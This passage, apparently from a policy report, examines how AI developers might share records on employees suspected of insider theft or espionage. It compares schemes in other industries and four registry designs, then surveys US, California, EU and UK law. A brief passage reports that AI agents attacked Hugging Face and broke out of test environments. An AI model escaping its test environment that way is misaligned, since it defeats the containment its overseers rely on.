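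It is harder to tell whether the database reduces fraud. Cifas publishes counts of the cases its members file, but a rise could reflect more fraud, more members or better detection. An applicant with an entry may struggle to find work at any large bank for six years, despite the rules on making enquiries before rejecting someone.

### Aid agencies

The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme began in 2019, after a scandal much like the case of the engineer who resigns during an inquiry. In 2011 Oxfam let the head of its Haiti operation resign during an investigation into sexual misconduct by staff. He then ran another charity's work in Bangladesh, and that charity later said Oxfam had not warned it.

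Under the scheme, a hiring agency asks the candidate's employers from the past five years whether they found that the person had committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment. Each employer replies on a standard form and, where the law allows, can also disclose an open investigation. Members promise to make and answer these requests, but no statute requires them to.

There is no central database that could be stolen, browsed or left with outdated entries. The hiring agency also hears directly from the employer that investigated, so it doesn't mistake a copy of that employer's record for independent evidence. But the method depends on candidates listing all their jobs, and it fails if a past employer has closed, keeps poor records or is in a country whose privacy law forbids an answer. A candidate who disputes an answer has to take it up with the employer that gave it, because there is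 no central register to correct.

According to the scheme's published counts, members have made tens of thousands of checks, and well under 1% have led an agency to reject a candidate. The scheme could still be worthwhile at that rate, because keeping one abuser away from vulnerable people may justify a lot of paperwork. Some offenders will also have decided not to apply because they knew they would be checked. But the counts cannot show how many rejected candidates would have offended again, or how many offenders passed the checks because a previous employer had never investigated them.

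### What AI developers lack

The three American schemes are based on law. Nuclear plants, airlines and brokerage firms have to file records, so a firm that files one is not singling anyone out or doing something its competitors don't. Pilots' employers have near-total immunity from lawsuits, and brokers' employers have it in New York. An AI developer that told a rival about a former engineer would be acting voluntarily, and no comparable statute would protect it.

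Each of the three also has a regulator that can inspect records and punish firms that ignore the rules. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such regimes need clear requirements, an authority with enough expertise, a way to check compliance and a means of enforcement, and that weakness in any of these leaves gaps. They expect a scheme run by AI developers to attract fewer firms and set lower standards than one the government enforces, though developers might feel more committed to rules they had written. Their study covers security in general, but the same incentives apply to personnel records.

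Cifas and the aid agencies run their schemes without a legal duty to file or a dedicated regulator, which suggests that AI developers could start one without waiting for Congress. Like the other schemes, these two have a fairly definite list of things to report. A bank can document a theft, an aid agency can document the findings of an investigation, and an airline has the examiner's report. Even the nuclear scheme, which allows officials to act on a broad judgement of character, often uses facts such as a failed drug test or an undisclosed arrest.

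AI developers can document copied files and undeclared second jobs just as easily, but they can seldom document a suspicion that somebody works for a foreign state. Such a suspicion may rest on a pattern of travel, a relative's employer or an agency's unexplained warning. The welder could bring court papers to show that the police had dropped the theft charge, but an engineer whom a former employer suspects of meeting an intelligence officer has no document that could prove the meeting was innocent.

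## What would a registry shared by AI developers look like?

Several of the largest AI developers already exchange security information, but nothing they have published suggests that they share reports on their own staff. A registry could be added to one of their existing channels or set up separately. Its designers would have to decide what counts as a record, who may read it and when to delete it.

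### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced AI models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which is suing Xuechen Li, is not one of them, though the Forum plans to try sharing information with other developers.

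The agreement covers three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in models, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard. "Threats" are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, and the information shared about them can include who might be responsible. "Capabilities of concern" are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

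Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including detecting threats, testing models and preparing for incidents. The Forum has built legal and technical safeguards to protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law.

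The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the Forum's members had exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. In April, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were also pooling information through the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's, and to identify who was responsible. People familiar with the work said the companies still shared little because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

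Rivals will help one another when the same outsiders are copying from all of them. They may have less reason to help when an engineer leaves one firm, because a rival could benefit from the departure.

The agreement might already cover some insiders. Its "threats" category includes "potential threat actors", which could mean an employee who tries to steal model weights for a foreign government, and one permitted use is "threat actor profiling". But the Forum's public descriptions never mention employees, and hiring is not among the nine permitted uses. A member that received an engineer's name could perhaps adjust its network monitoring, but would probably break the rules if it rejected the engineer's job application on that basis. Because the category concerns unauthorised access to models, it also may not cover someone who copies training code they were allowed to open.

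### Plans for a sharing centre

In many industries, companies warn one another about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said in February 2026 that a draft plan for the centre was passing between government departments and had no timeline.

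The centre does not appear to have opened since. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that by November CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. The task force has discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

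Even if the centre opens, it may not serve AI developers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the centre in the Action Plan is meant for industries that use AI, such as power companies and banks. They want a centre that would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the large cloud companies and the national security agencies. The agencies would send developers profiles of likely attackers, and the developers would report incidents and new methods of attack.

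Gekker and colleagues also favour an ISAC, and they count insider risk among the threats that developers should tackle together. They suggest removing identifying details from incident reports. The centre could then tell every developer how an insider had smuggled files out, but not who the insider was. That would help firms monitor their existing staff, and it would harm far fewer innocent people than a registry might. But it would not help a firm decide whether to hire a particular engineer.

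Other new schemes have less to do with personnel. More than 100 organisations have proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The federal government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software flaws that AI models discover (Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). That body might one day be well suited to run a registry, but the companies have given no sign that they intend this.

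### Where the information would come from

None of these plans describes a register of named staff, so the design below is hypothetical. It is based on other industries' schemes and the known cases at AI developers.

Previous employers know things that nobody else does, such as which files an engineer copied, where the files went, and what the engineer said when asked. But they can misread the evidence. A manager may have approved the copying and forgotten, or an AI agent may have moved the files while working under the engineer's account. An employer that has just lost an engineer to a rival also has a motive to assume wrongdoing.

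Government agencies hold travel, banking and intelligence records that companies cannot obtain. The agencies' mistakes are the hardest to correct, because neither the company nor the candidate sees the evidence. Agencies also know most about the countries they watch most closely, so an agency may have no information about a candidate from elsewhere only because it has not looked.

Court records are better documented, and defendants can answer the charges, but the records arrive late and can change. A registry that copied Linwei Ding's espionage convictions in January 2026 would have been out of date by August. Sanctions lists are also public, but a search can easily match someone else with the same name.

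Commercial researchers, such as Strider Technologies, search public sources in many languages. A competent researcher would have found Abdulrahman Alfozan's position in Riyadh, but public sources can be inconsistent, and they give different dates for when he started. Researchers can also make ordinary ties look sinister by listing them all on one page. If four developers buy the same report and each files it with the registry, the registry will have four records of one finding.

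The candidate knows more than any of these sources but may lie. An honest engineer can use a disclosure form, such as the one Thiergart and colleagues propose, to explain a foreign post or an old inquiry. A spy will leave things out, though the company may notice.

Without a registry, a hiring firm can already search court records and sanctions lists, buy research on the candidate, and question them directly. Copying the results into a registry would mostly add duplicates and outdated entries. The firm mainly lacks what previous employers know about the candidate, so a registry should probably hold those employers' reports and little else.

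### What goes into a record

Suppose an engineer called Petra Novak works for an AI developer called Alder. On 3 March Alder's security team notices that her account has copied 600 files of training code to a personal drive. She says that she wanted to work over the weekend and that her manager agreed, but the manager doesn't remember this. Alder asks to examine the drive, but on 20 March she resigns without handing it over. In April she applies to Birch, a competitor, for a job with access to model weights.

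Alder has to decide whether it knows enough to file a record. Cifas's standard is evidence fit to take to the police. That is stricter than suspicion alone, which would fill the registry with harmless people, but less strict than a conviction, which would add nothing to the court records.

AI developers could adapt this standard by requiring a firm to document a specific act that broke a written rule, show the person the evidence, and consider their reply before making an entry. Alder could eventually record that Novak copied files to a personal drive, but not that she was working for a foreign state, because it has no evidence about that.

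Unfinished inquiries are harder to handle. If Alder must reach a decision before filing anything, anyone can avoid a record by resigning early. But if it may file the allegation immediately, other firms will read a claim that nobody has tested.

Nuclear plants use a marker that names the company holding unresolved information. Alder could file a similar marker that gives no details of the allegation and lapses after 90 days unless Alder finishes the inquiry. The deadline would give Alder a reason to complete an inquiry into someone who no longer works there. Novak could help settle the matter by handing over the drive.

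| Field | While the inquiry is open | If Alder decides against her |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, date of birth, and how Alder checked them | The same |
| What she did | Blank | Copied 600 internal files to a personal drive on 3 March |
| Rule she broke | Blank | Alder's written ban on personal storage |
| Evidence | Blank | A network log, and her admission that she copied the files |
| Her answer | Blank | She says her manager agreed |
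| Origin | Event number, and a contact at Alder | The same, and who first saw the log |
| Expiry | 18 June | A fixed date some years ahead |

The record should leave out her nationality, birthplace and relatives, because they aren't evidence that she broke a rule. It should also leave out the names of the files and projects, which could reveal to Birch what Alder is working on.

### Finding the right person

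A search by name alone can fail in two ways. Novak's Czech passport might use the feminine form, Nováková, while her American payslips use Novak, so a search under one spelling could miss a record under the other. The search could also find another Petra Novak who has never worked in AI.

Adding a date of birth to a name doesn't always identify one person. If 1,000 people share a name and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 30 years, a given person has about a 9 per cent chance of sharing an exact date of birth with at least one of the others. Passport numbers are more distinctive, but they change when people renew their passports, and people with two nationalities may have two passports.

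The operator would need several identifiers for each person. A member of its staff should confirm any match, preferably with a photograph, before the querying firm sees the record. The firm contributing the record also needs to have verified the employee's real identity, or it could file the record against the victim of a stolen identity.

### Counting one incident once

If Birch reads Alder's marker and turns Novak down, it should not be able to file its own record, because it has learned nothing new about her. The operator could enforce this by giving each incident an event number and refusing any entry that does not describe a new act that the contributor observed itself. A querying firm would then see one event, however many firms had rejected Novak because of it.

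Now suppose another developer, Cedar, hires her and, a year later, catches her breaking a rule. Cedar's report describes a new event, but it may not be independent of Alder's. If Cedar had read Alder's record, it probably watched her more closely than her colleagues, and people under close watch get caught for small things that others get away with. The operator logs searches, so it can add to Cedar's report that Cedar had already seen Alder's. This warns the next reader about the bias but doesn't remove it.

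Nobody has measured how quickly the risk from a former rule-breaker declines over time at AI developers, so any expiry date would be a judgement. A marker for a careless breach might reasonably expire after a year or two, and one for deliberate copying after five or six. If Alder clears Novak, the operator should delete the marker at once and use the search log to tell Birch, which may have kept a note of it.

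### Four ways to build it

How much Birch learns about Novak depends on how the firms organise the exchange. Four designs seem plausible: a central register, direct statements between employers, a government body that returns a recommendation, and an escrow.

In a central register, one operator stores every record. Birch gets Novak's consent, searches for her and finds the marker within minutes. Birch can then ask Alder what happened. The search works even if her CV omits Alder. But if the operator accepts only records of finished inquiries, Birch finds nothing and may wrongly take this as evidence that she left on good terms.

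A central register would also be an attractive target for theft. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find engineers with grievances and damaged careers, who might be easier to recruit, and to check whether anyone had noticed its own agents. Gekker and colleagues warn that any sharing system could increase risk rather than reduce it if it were compromised.

With direct statements, the method aid agencies use, nobody keeps central records. Birch sends Alder a standard list of questions. If Alder answers fully, Birch learns more than under any other design: what Novak copied, what she said about it, and that Alder never examined the drive. Birch can ask follow-up questions and ask Novak to respond to the whole account. But a nervous lawyer at Alder might confirm only her dates of employment. Alder also finds out that she is applying to Birch, so Birch should not send the questions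 until it has made her a conditional offer.

A government body could combine Alder's report with its own files and send Birch only a recommendation. If the agency knows that Novak has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, this is the only one of the four designs likely to let that knowledge affect Birch's decision. If the agency knows nothing beyond Alder's report, it has to base its recommendation on an unfinished inquiry, and it knows less about Alder's files and rules than Alder does. Birch might receive the same recommendation, "do not give access to weights", in either case.

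In an escrow, Alder deposits a sealed report that neither the operator nor any other firm can read. Cryptography could help keep it sealed. The report opens only if another firm independently reports the same person. Nobody else has reported Novak, so Birch gets the same answer it would get for someone with a clean record. If Birch hires her and later catches her copying files, it can deposit its own report, and both will open.

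| Design | What Birch learns in April | What Birch could easily get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Central register | That Alder has an open question about her, and whom to ask | Treating an open question as proof |
| Direct statement | The full story, or only her dates of employment | Taking a guarded answer as a clean record |
| Government recommendation | Whether to give her access, without reasons | Assuming that the agency has secret evidence |
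| Escrow | Nothing | Assuming that no firm has reported her |

The escrow protects harmless people best, but it also misses the most agents. In the earlier worked example, a check flagged 80 per cent of agents and 3 per cent of harmless people. Suppose someone who has worked for two developers applies to a third, and each previous employer reports people at those rates and makes its mistakes independently.

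With a central register, the third developer would find at least one report on 96 per cent of agents and about 6 per cent of harmless applicants. With an escrow, it would see reports on 64 per cent of agents and 0.09 per cent of harmless applicants, or about one in 1,100. Applicants who have worked for only one developer would never trigger the escrow. Real employers would surely catch fewer than 80 per cent of trained agents. If they caught 30 per cent, the third developer would see reports on 51 per cent of agents with two past employers under the register, and on only 9 per cent under the escrow.

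Direct statements between firms seem the easiest place to start. Two firms could begin with a common form, and there would be no central database to steal. But the form would do little if firms had no reason to answer it honestly.

### Why firms might report too little

Alder gains almost nothing by reporting Novak. An accurate warning benefits Birch, which competes with Alder for customers and staff, and Novak may sue if the warning is wrong. Reporting her also means admitting that an employee took 600 files, which Alder may not want its investors to know. Alder might prefer to let her leave quietly in return for the drive.

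Developers have been slow to disclose other embarrassing incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in summer 2026, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further cases of agents breaking out of their test environments. CNA reports that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the incidents, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

Companies seem more willing to share technical information. SAFE would give them no legal protection for what they disclose, but Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios (*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026) that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, though Nvidia is in a favourable position to say so, and reports about faulty AI agents don't carry the risk of a defamation suit from their subject, as reports about staff would.

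Some firms might search the registry and never contribute. Gekker and colleagues say that a sharing body needs clear expectations about contributions, and ways to stop members from using shared information without contributing any. A body that shares software flaws could require each member to submit a minimum number. A quota for reports on staff would be a bad idea, because a firm with no real cases would have to accuse someone without cause to meet it.

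### Why firms might report too much

Once filing is easy and safe, firms may have an incentive to report too much rather than too little. Nobody at Alder will lose their job for filing a weak report on Novak, but someone might if Alder files nothing and she later steals Birch's model. The security team can protect itself by reporting every doubtful departure, but this harms the people reported and their next employers.

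A firm could also use reports to discourage staff from leaving. If engineers know that moving to a rival tends to bring an inquiry and a marker in the registry, some will stay. Alder wouldn't have to invent violations, because many engineers have at some point copied a file to the wrong place, and it could search only the logs of those who resign.

Giving contributors broad immunity from lawsuits, as American law does for pilots' employers, would make them less afraid to report, but it would also protect those who report carelessly or selfishly. Fining firms for failing to report would encourage them to file a report whenever they were in doubt.

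Each year, an auditor could take a random sample of a firm's closed inquiries, including those on people who stayed, and apply the entry standard to each. It would count the cases the firm failed to report and those it reported wrongly. If Alder reported 30 per cent of leavers who broke the storage rule but none of the people who broke it and stayed, the auditor would have good reason to ask why.

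## What do privacy and employment laws require of a shared registry?

A shared registry would have to comply with American laws on background checks, which apply to many kinds of information besides credit histories. California, where most leading AI developers are based, adds stricter rules. European and British law would apply to records from offices there. Discrimination and defamation law would limit what firms could write and how they could use it. Many of these laws let people see and challenge records about them, but people disagree about whether that right should extend to counter-intelligence checks.

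### When the operator becomes a consumer reporting agency

The main federal law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. Under its definitions in the U.S. Code, a consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports on them to others, whether for fees, for dues or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis". The reports can concern a person's character or reputation as well as their credit, and employers may use them in hiring.

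A central register for AI developers would fit this definition closely, even if it were a non-profit owned by its members. American retailers once shared a similar database, Esteem, which listed employees accused of theft. Workers sued under the FCRA, targeting companies that ran the database.

The Act mostly does not cover direct statements between employers, because it excludes reports that contain only the reporter's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. Alder, the developer in the earlier example, can therefore tell Birch what it saw Petra Novak do. J. J. Keller's *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a compliance guide, lists an employer's description of a worker's job performance as an example of an excluded report. The guide says the exclusion does not cover information from outside the reporter's own experience. Alder could lose the exclusion if it added that another developer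 also had doubts about Novak.

Suppose Alder hires an outside firm to investigate the 600 files Novak copied. Employers normally need a person's written permission before they get an outside report on them, but the FCRA makes an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct at work. Alder has to give Novak a summary of the report only after it acts against her, and the summary can leave out the names of people interviewed.

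The exception applies only if the outside firm's report stays with Alder, its agents, government bodies and a few others, such as the self-regulatory organisations that supervise brokers. Neither Birch nor a registry is on that list. Alder should therefore give the registry what it finds in its own network logs, but not the outside firm's report.

### What federal law would then require

Before searching the registry for Novak, Birch would have to get her written authorisation and tell her, in a document containing nothing else, that it may obtain a report on her. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, it would also have to certify that it will not use the report to break equal-opportunity law. If Birch planned to reject her even partly because of the report, it would first have to give her a copy and a description of her rights.

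The operator also has duties under the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* (2023), which requires it to make users identify themselves and certify why they want the information. A developer could not lawfully browse the records of a rival's engineers out of curiosity.

If Novak disputes a record, the operator normally has 30 days to reinvestigate and must correct or delete anything it cannot verify. This works well for a claim that she copied 600 files, which the operator can check by asking Alder for the log, but badly for a marker showing only that Alder has an open question about her. The marker stays accurate for as long as the inquiry is open, however weak the suspicion. She could add a statement giving her side, but only the registry's own rules, such as a 90-day limit, would remove the marker.

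An escrow, which keeps each report sealed until a second firm reports the same person, has a different problem. The FCRA gives people a right to see their file, which includes everything an agency holds on them "regardless of how the information is stored". A sealed report seems to be part of that file, but the operator cannot open it. The designers might have to let Novak unseal her own report, which would also let a real spy find out whether a former employer had become suspicious.

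Federal law does little to limit the reporting of old records. Consumer reporting agencies generally may not report adverse information, other than convictions, that is more than seven years old. But under the U.S. Code, this limit does not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which must include nearly every engineering job at a leading AI developer.

The FCRA has a national security exception, but it covers only US government agencies deciding who may see classified information, so a private developer cannot use it to protect model weights. The head of an agency can delay showing a person the report on them if they find in writing that disclosure would, for example, endanger someone or seriously jeopardise the investigation. When the investigation ends, the agency must give the person a copy with any classified parts removed.

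### California's stricter rules

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) covers reports on a person's character or reputation, whatever the source of the information. Its definition of a reporting agency, as published by FindLaw, applies to those that charge "monetary fees or dues" and, unlike the federal definition, does not mention non-profit cooperatives. A registry that charged its members nothing might therefore fall outside the California law, though not the federal one.

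Under ICRAA, Birch would have to name the agency, describe the inquiry and give Novak a box to tick if she wants a copy of the report. If she ticks it, Birch must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report, according to the text on FindLaw. Federal law requires Birch to give her a copy only if it is about to act against her, whereas California law entitles her to one even if she gets the job.

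California also limits the reporting of adverse information, including convictions, to seven years, even for well-paid jobs. Agencies must stop reporting an arrest or indictment once they learn that it did not lead to a conviction (FindLaw). An operator that had listed all of Linwei Ding's charges would probably have had to drop the espionage counts when the judge threw them out, while keeping the theft convictions.

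Another rule makes it hard to store an allegation and reissue it for years. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.30*, an agency that has used adverse information in one report may not repeat it in a later one unless it has verified the information again or received it within the past three months. Updated public records are exempt. Suppose Birch searches for Novak in June, after Alder has decided against her, and a third developer, Cedar, searches in November. The operator would have to check the allegation about the copied files with Alder again before reporting it to Cedar. A central register would work more like an index of whom to ask, which is slower but less likely to spread outdated claims.

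California's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* (ICRAA) sets damages for a violation at $10,000 or the person's actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court can add punitive damages if the violation was grossly negligent or wilful. Airlines can require pilots to give up the right to sue over shared records, but AI developers could not make applicants sign away their rights under ICRAA, because the Act voids any waiver.

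### Should candidates see a counter-intelligence report?

Lyons argued in Senate testimony that a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with a job candidate. A report listing the meetings and payments investigators had found would show a foreign intelligence service which of its methods had failed. Lyons wants Congress to override ICRAA and give companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence.

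ICRAA allows these checks with the candidate's permission, so Lyons overstated the problem in telling the senators that the law in effect prevents them. The agency can generally withhold its sources unless the candidate sues. The law also doesn't restrict most checks that an employer carries out itself, although the employer must supply copies of any public records it uses, such as court judgments. A developer with its own counter-intelligence staff can therefore do much of this work outside ICRAA. Lyons's objection matters more for companies that buy reports from specialists, and it would matter for a registry.

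Even if ICRAA were overridden, the FCRA would still require Birch to show Novak the report before rejecting her because of it. To keep reports secret, Congress would have to change that federal law as well.

Just Security suggests a narrower override that would suspend only the state's procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. It also suggests the arrangement described earlier, in which government returns only a recommendation. Neither the broader override nor the narrower one appears to have become law by December 2026.

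To see what a candidate would lose, suppose researchers tell Birch that Petra Novak took money from a foreign military university, when the money went to someone else with the same name. At present, the candidate can ask for the report, see the mistake and have the agency investigate it.

Lyons's proposal would end her right to a copy on request. If Birch hired her anyway, the mistake could stay in the researchers' files until her next job application. If Congress removed the federal duty as well, Birch and the next developer could both reject her without telling her about the university.

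The narrower override would harm her just as much if she applied to work with model weights, but would not affect her if she applied for a job as a designer. It would affect far fewer people, but they would be the people developers investigate most deeply, and there are more opportunities for error in a deeper investigation.

If the government kept the report, neither Novak nor Birch would see the claim, so neither could spot the mistake. This option seems the worst of the three for an innocent candidate, unless the agency offers an independent review.

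Congress could instead let developers delay the copy and remove the sensitive parts, as federal agencies do under the FCRA's national security exception. Novak could then point out that she is the wrong person without learning who the informant was. The job might be gone by the time she received the copy, so the developer would need to let her answer the main allegation before it decided.

### Applicants' data and automated decisions in California

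The California Consumer Privacy Act gives job applicants rights over the data that larger for-profit companies hold on them, including rights to see and correct it. The act exempts most activity that the FCRA already regulates. It would therefore affect Alder's own logs and inquiry files more than the registry's reports.

New regulations under this law will restrict automated decisions about jobs from 1 January 2027. Employers that let software make these decisions without meaningful human involvement will have to assess the risks, notify people beforehand and honour certain rights to opt out, according to the law firm Littler. The rules would clearly apply to software that rejected every applicant with a registry entry.

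Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a decision falls outside the regulations if the person making it understands the software's output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to decide differently. A recruiter who confirms every rejection without considering other information would not meet this test.

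According to National Law Review, employers need not offer an opt-out for software used exclusively to detect security incidents or prevent fraud. That exemption may cover a program that watches for unusual downloads, but it is much less clear whether it covers a registry search used to choose between applicants.

Separate state rules, in force since October 2025, apply California's discrimination law to automated employment decisions. Employers must keep the related records, including the software's outputs, for four years, according to Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*. These records could outlast a mistake that the registry has promised to delete. If Alder clears Novak, the operator can erase the marker at once, but Birch may have to keep a log showing that its software found one. Birch should store such logs where its recruiters cannot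 search them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law in 2026 that covers existing staff. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the decision (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The law does not cover hiring, and in 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader version that did.

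### Europe and Britain

Whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies depends on where organisations and people are, not on citizenship. It would cover Novak if she worked at Alder's Dublin office, but her Czech passport would not extend it to her job in California. Britain has kept a close copy of the GDPR, and this British version covers Google DeepMind's staff in London.

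The GDPR requires a lawful basis for handling personal data. American law relies heavily on written authorisation, but European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as valid, because someone who needs a job can't freely refuse. People can also withdraw consent at any time, so a guilty engineer could do so when a firm filed a record about them in the registry.

The more plausible basis is "legitimate interests". Alder would have to show that it had a genuine interest in sharing the record, that it could not achieve the same thing less intrusively, and that Novak's interests did not outweigh its own. The second condition favours direct statements over a central register, because they give Birch the same facts without leaving a copy in a third place. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the balancing test for several interests, including crime prevention. Sharing must still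 be necessary for that purpose, though, and breaking a company's rule on file storage is not always a crime.

Article 10 of the GDPR is a bigger obstacle. It allows organisations to handle data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. Only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions. British law expressly applies the restriction on handling data to alleged offences. A record that Novak "stole trade secrets" would therefore need specific legal authority, whereas one that she copied files against company policy might not. Careful wording will not always avoid the restriction, because the same act can both breach policy and be a crime.

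British law provides some authority for shared registries, including conditions that permit the processing of personal data to prevent fraud and other unlawful acts. These conditions help bodies such as Cifas to operate. The rules vary between EU countries, so a single European registry would need legal advice in each one.

An organisation that obtains data about someone from a third party must also tell that person, normally within a month, and give them a copy if they ask. There are exceptions, for instance where telling them would seriously impair the purpose of the work. Lyons's dispute would therefore also arise in Europe, where Congress could not settle it.

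The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

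A registry that gave Novak a risk score of 83 out of 100 could be in the same position, even if a manager at Birch signed the rejection. An operator that passed on Alder's factual account, without a score or a recommendation, would face much less legal risk. Britain's 2025 Act permits more automated decisions than the EU does, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

Before starting the registry, the firms would almost certainly have to complete a data protection impact assessment, which describes the risks to the people listed in it and how the firms will reduce them. If a high risk remained, they would have to consult the regulator.

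Sending European records to an American operator requires a further legal safeguard. Many American companies rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which they certify that they follow certain rules. Only organisations under the authority of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can join, which excludes many non-profits. A non-profit operator might instead need standard contract terms and an assessment of whether American surveillance law undermines them. Keeping European records in Europe would be simpler, but answering a query from a developer in California would still be a transfer.

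### National origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars American employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by national origin. So Birch could not search the registry only for candidates born in China, even if it treated every result fairly. It should search for everyone who applies for the same kind of job.

A rule that treats everyone alike can also break Title VII if it excludes far more people of one national origin and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. A rule against hiring anyone with relatives in a country that spies on the United States might be illegal for this reason. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but rejected candidates can still sue.

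Title VII lets employers turn away someone who fails a security requirement that the government has imposed under a statute or executive order. A registry that companies run voluntarily would not count as such a requirement.

Citizenship comes under a different law, the Immigration and Nationality Act. It forbids most employers from refusing to hire citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The main exception is for discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. Engineers on temporary work visas lack this protection, although Title VII still protects them from discrimination based on national origin.

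Some companies have wrongly thought that export controls allowed them to reject applicants because of their citizenship or immigration status. Honda Aircraft paid a $44,626 penalty in 2019 to settle Justice Department claims that it had misread the rules and unlawfully excluded non-citizens in its job advertisements. In August 2023 the department sued SpaceX, alleging that for years it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them. SpaceX had said publicly that export law let it hire only citizens and permanent residents, but the rules treat refugees and people with asylum the same as citizens for this purpose.

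SpaceX denied discriminating and challenged the constitutionality of the proceedings, which a federal judge in Texas halted. The department dropped the case in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. A developer would be unwise to treat the outcome as permission, because the statute has not changed and later administrations can enforce it.

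### Defamation

Novak could sue Alder for defamation if it damaged her reputation with a false statement of fact. Truth is a defence, so an entry that says "copied 600 internal files to a personal drive on 3 March" is much safer than one that says "security risk". Even a marker with no details may imply that she did something wrong.

Most American states also give employers a qualified privilege, which protects an honest mistake in a reference. In California an employer loses it by acting with malice, which means out of ill will or without reasonable grounds for believing the statement. An employer can also lose the privilege by sharing the information with people who have no legitimate interest in it.

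California's civil code specifically protects statements about an applicant's job performance that are based on credible evidence, but only if a prospective employer asks for them. This rule fits direct exchanges between firms well, because Birch asks Alder about Novak after she applies. It fits a central register less well, because Alder would file its record before anyone asked. Alder could instead rely on the general privilege for people with a common interest, but whether every AI developer has an interest in every departing engineer is an open question.

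The FCRA would give contributors some legal protection in return for the duties it imposes. It blocks many defamation, privacy and negligence claims over information that people learn through disclosures made under the Act, unless the contributor supplied false information with malice or intent to injure. This protection is much weaker than the near-total immunity that pilots' employers have.

British employers also have a qualified privilege, but they can be liable for carelessness. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care when writing a reference for a former employee. Alder's London office could therefore have to compensate Novak for failing to check its report with her manager, even if it believed everything in the report.

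The table sets out what these duties would mean for the design of a registry.

| Legal duty | Design feature |
|---|---|
| Permitted purpose and written authorisation (FCRA, ICRAA) | No search without a named candidate's signed form; a log of every search |
| Copy of the report for the candidate (FCRA, ICRAA) | Records written so that the candidate can read them, with sources and project names removed |
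| Reinvestigation of disputes (FCRA, ICRAA) | A 30-day deadline, a contact at the contributor, and deletion of anything it cannot verify |
| Limits on old and repeated information (ICRAA) | Expiry within seven years; a fresh check with the contributor before reuse |
| Lawful basis and necessity (GDPR) | As little central storage as possible; no reliance on consent in Europe |
| Restrictions on data about offences (GDPR) | Factual accounts of broken rules; legal authority in each country for anything that alleges a crime |
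| Limits on automated decisions (California, GDPR) | No scores or automatic rejections; a reviewer with authority to disagree |
| Impact assessment and rules on transfers (GDPR) | An assessment before launch; European records stored in Europe, with safeguards for each answer sent abroad |
| No discrimination by origin or citizenship | The same search for everyone applying for the same kind of job; no field for nationality or birthplace |
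| Qualified privilege and reasonable care (defamation and negligence) | Specific, documented facts, checked with the people involved and released only when a prospective employer asks |

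## How could a registry become a blacklist, and what prevents it?

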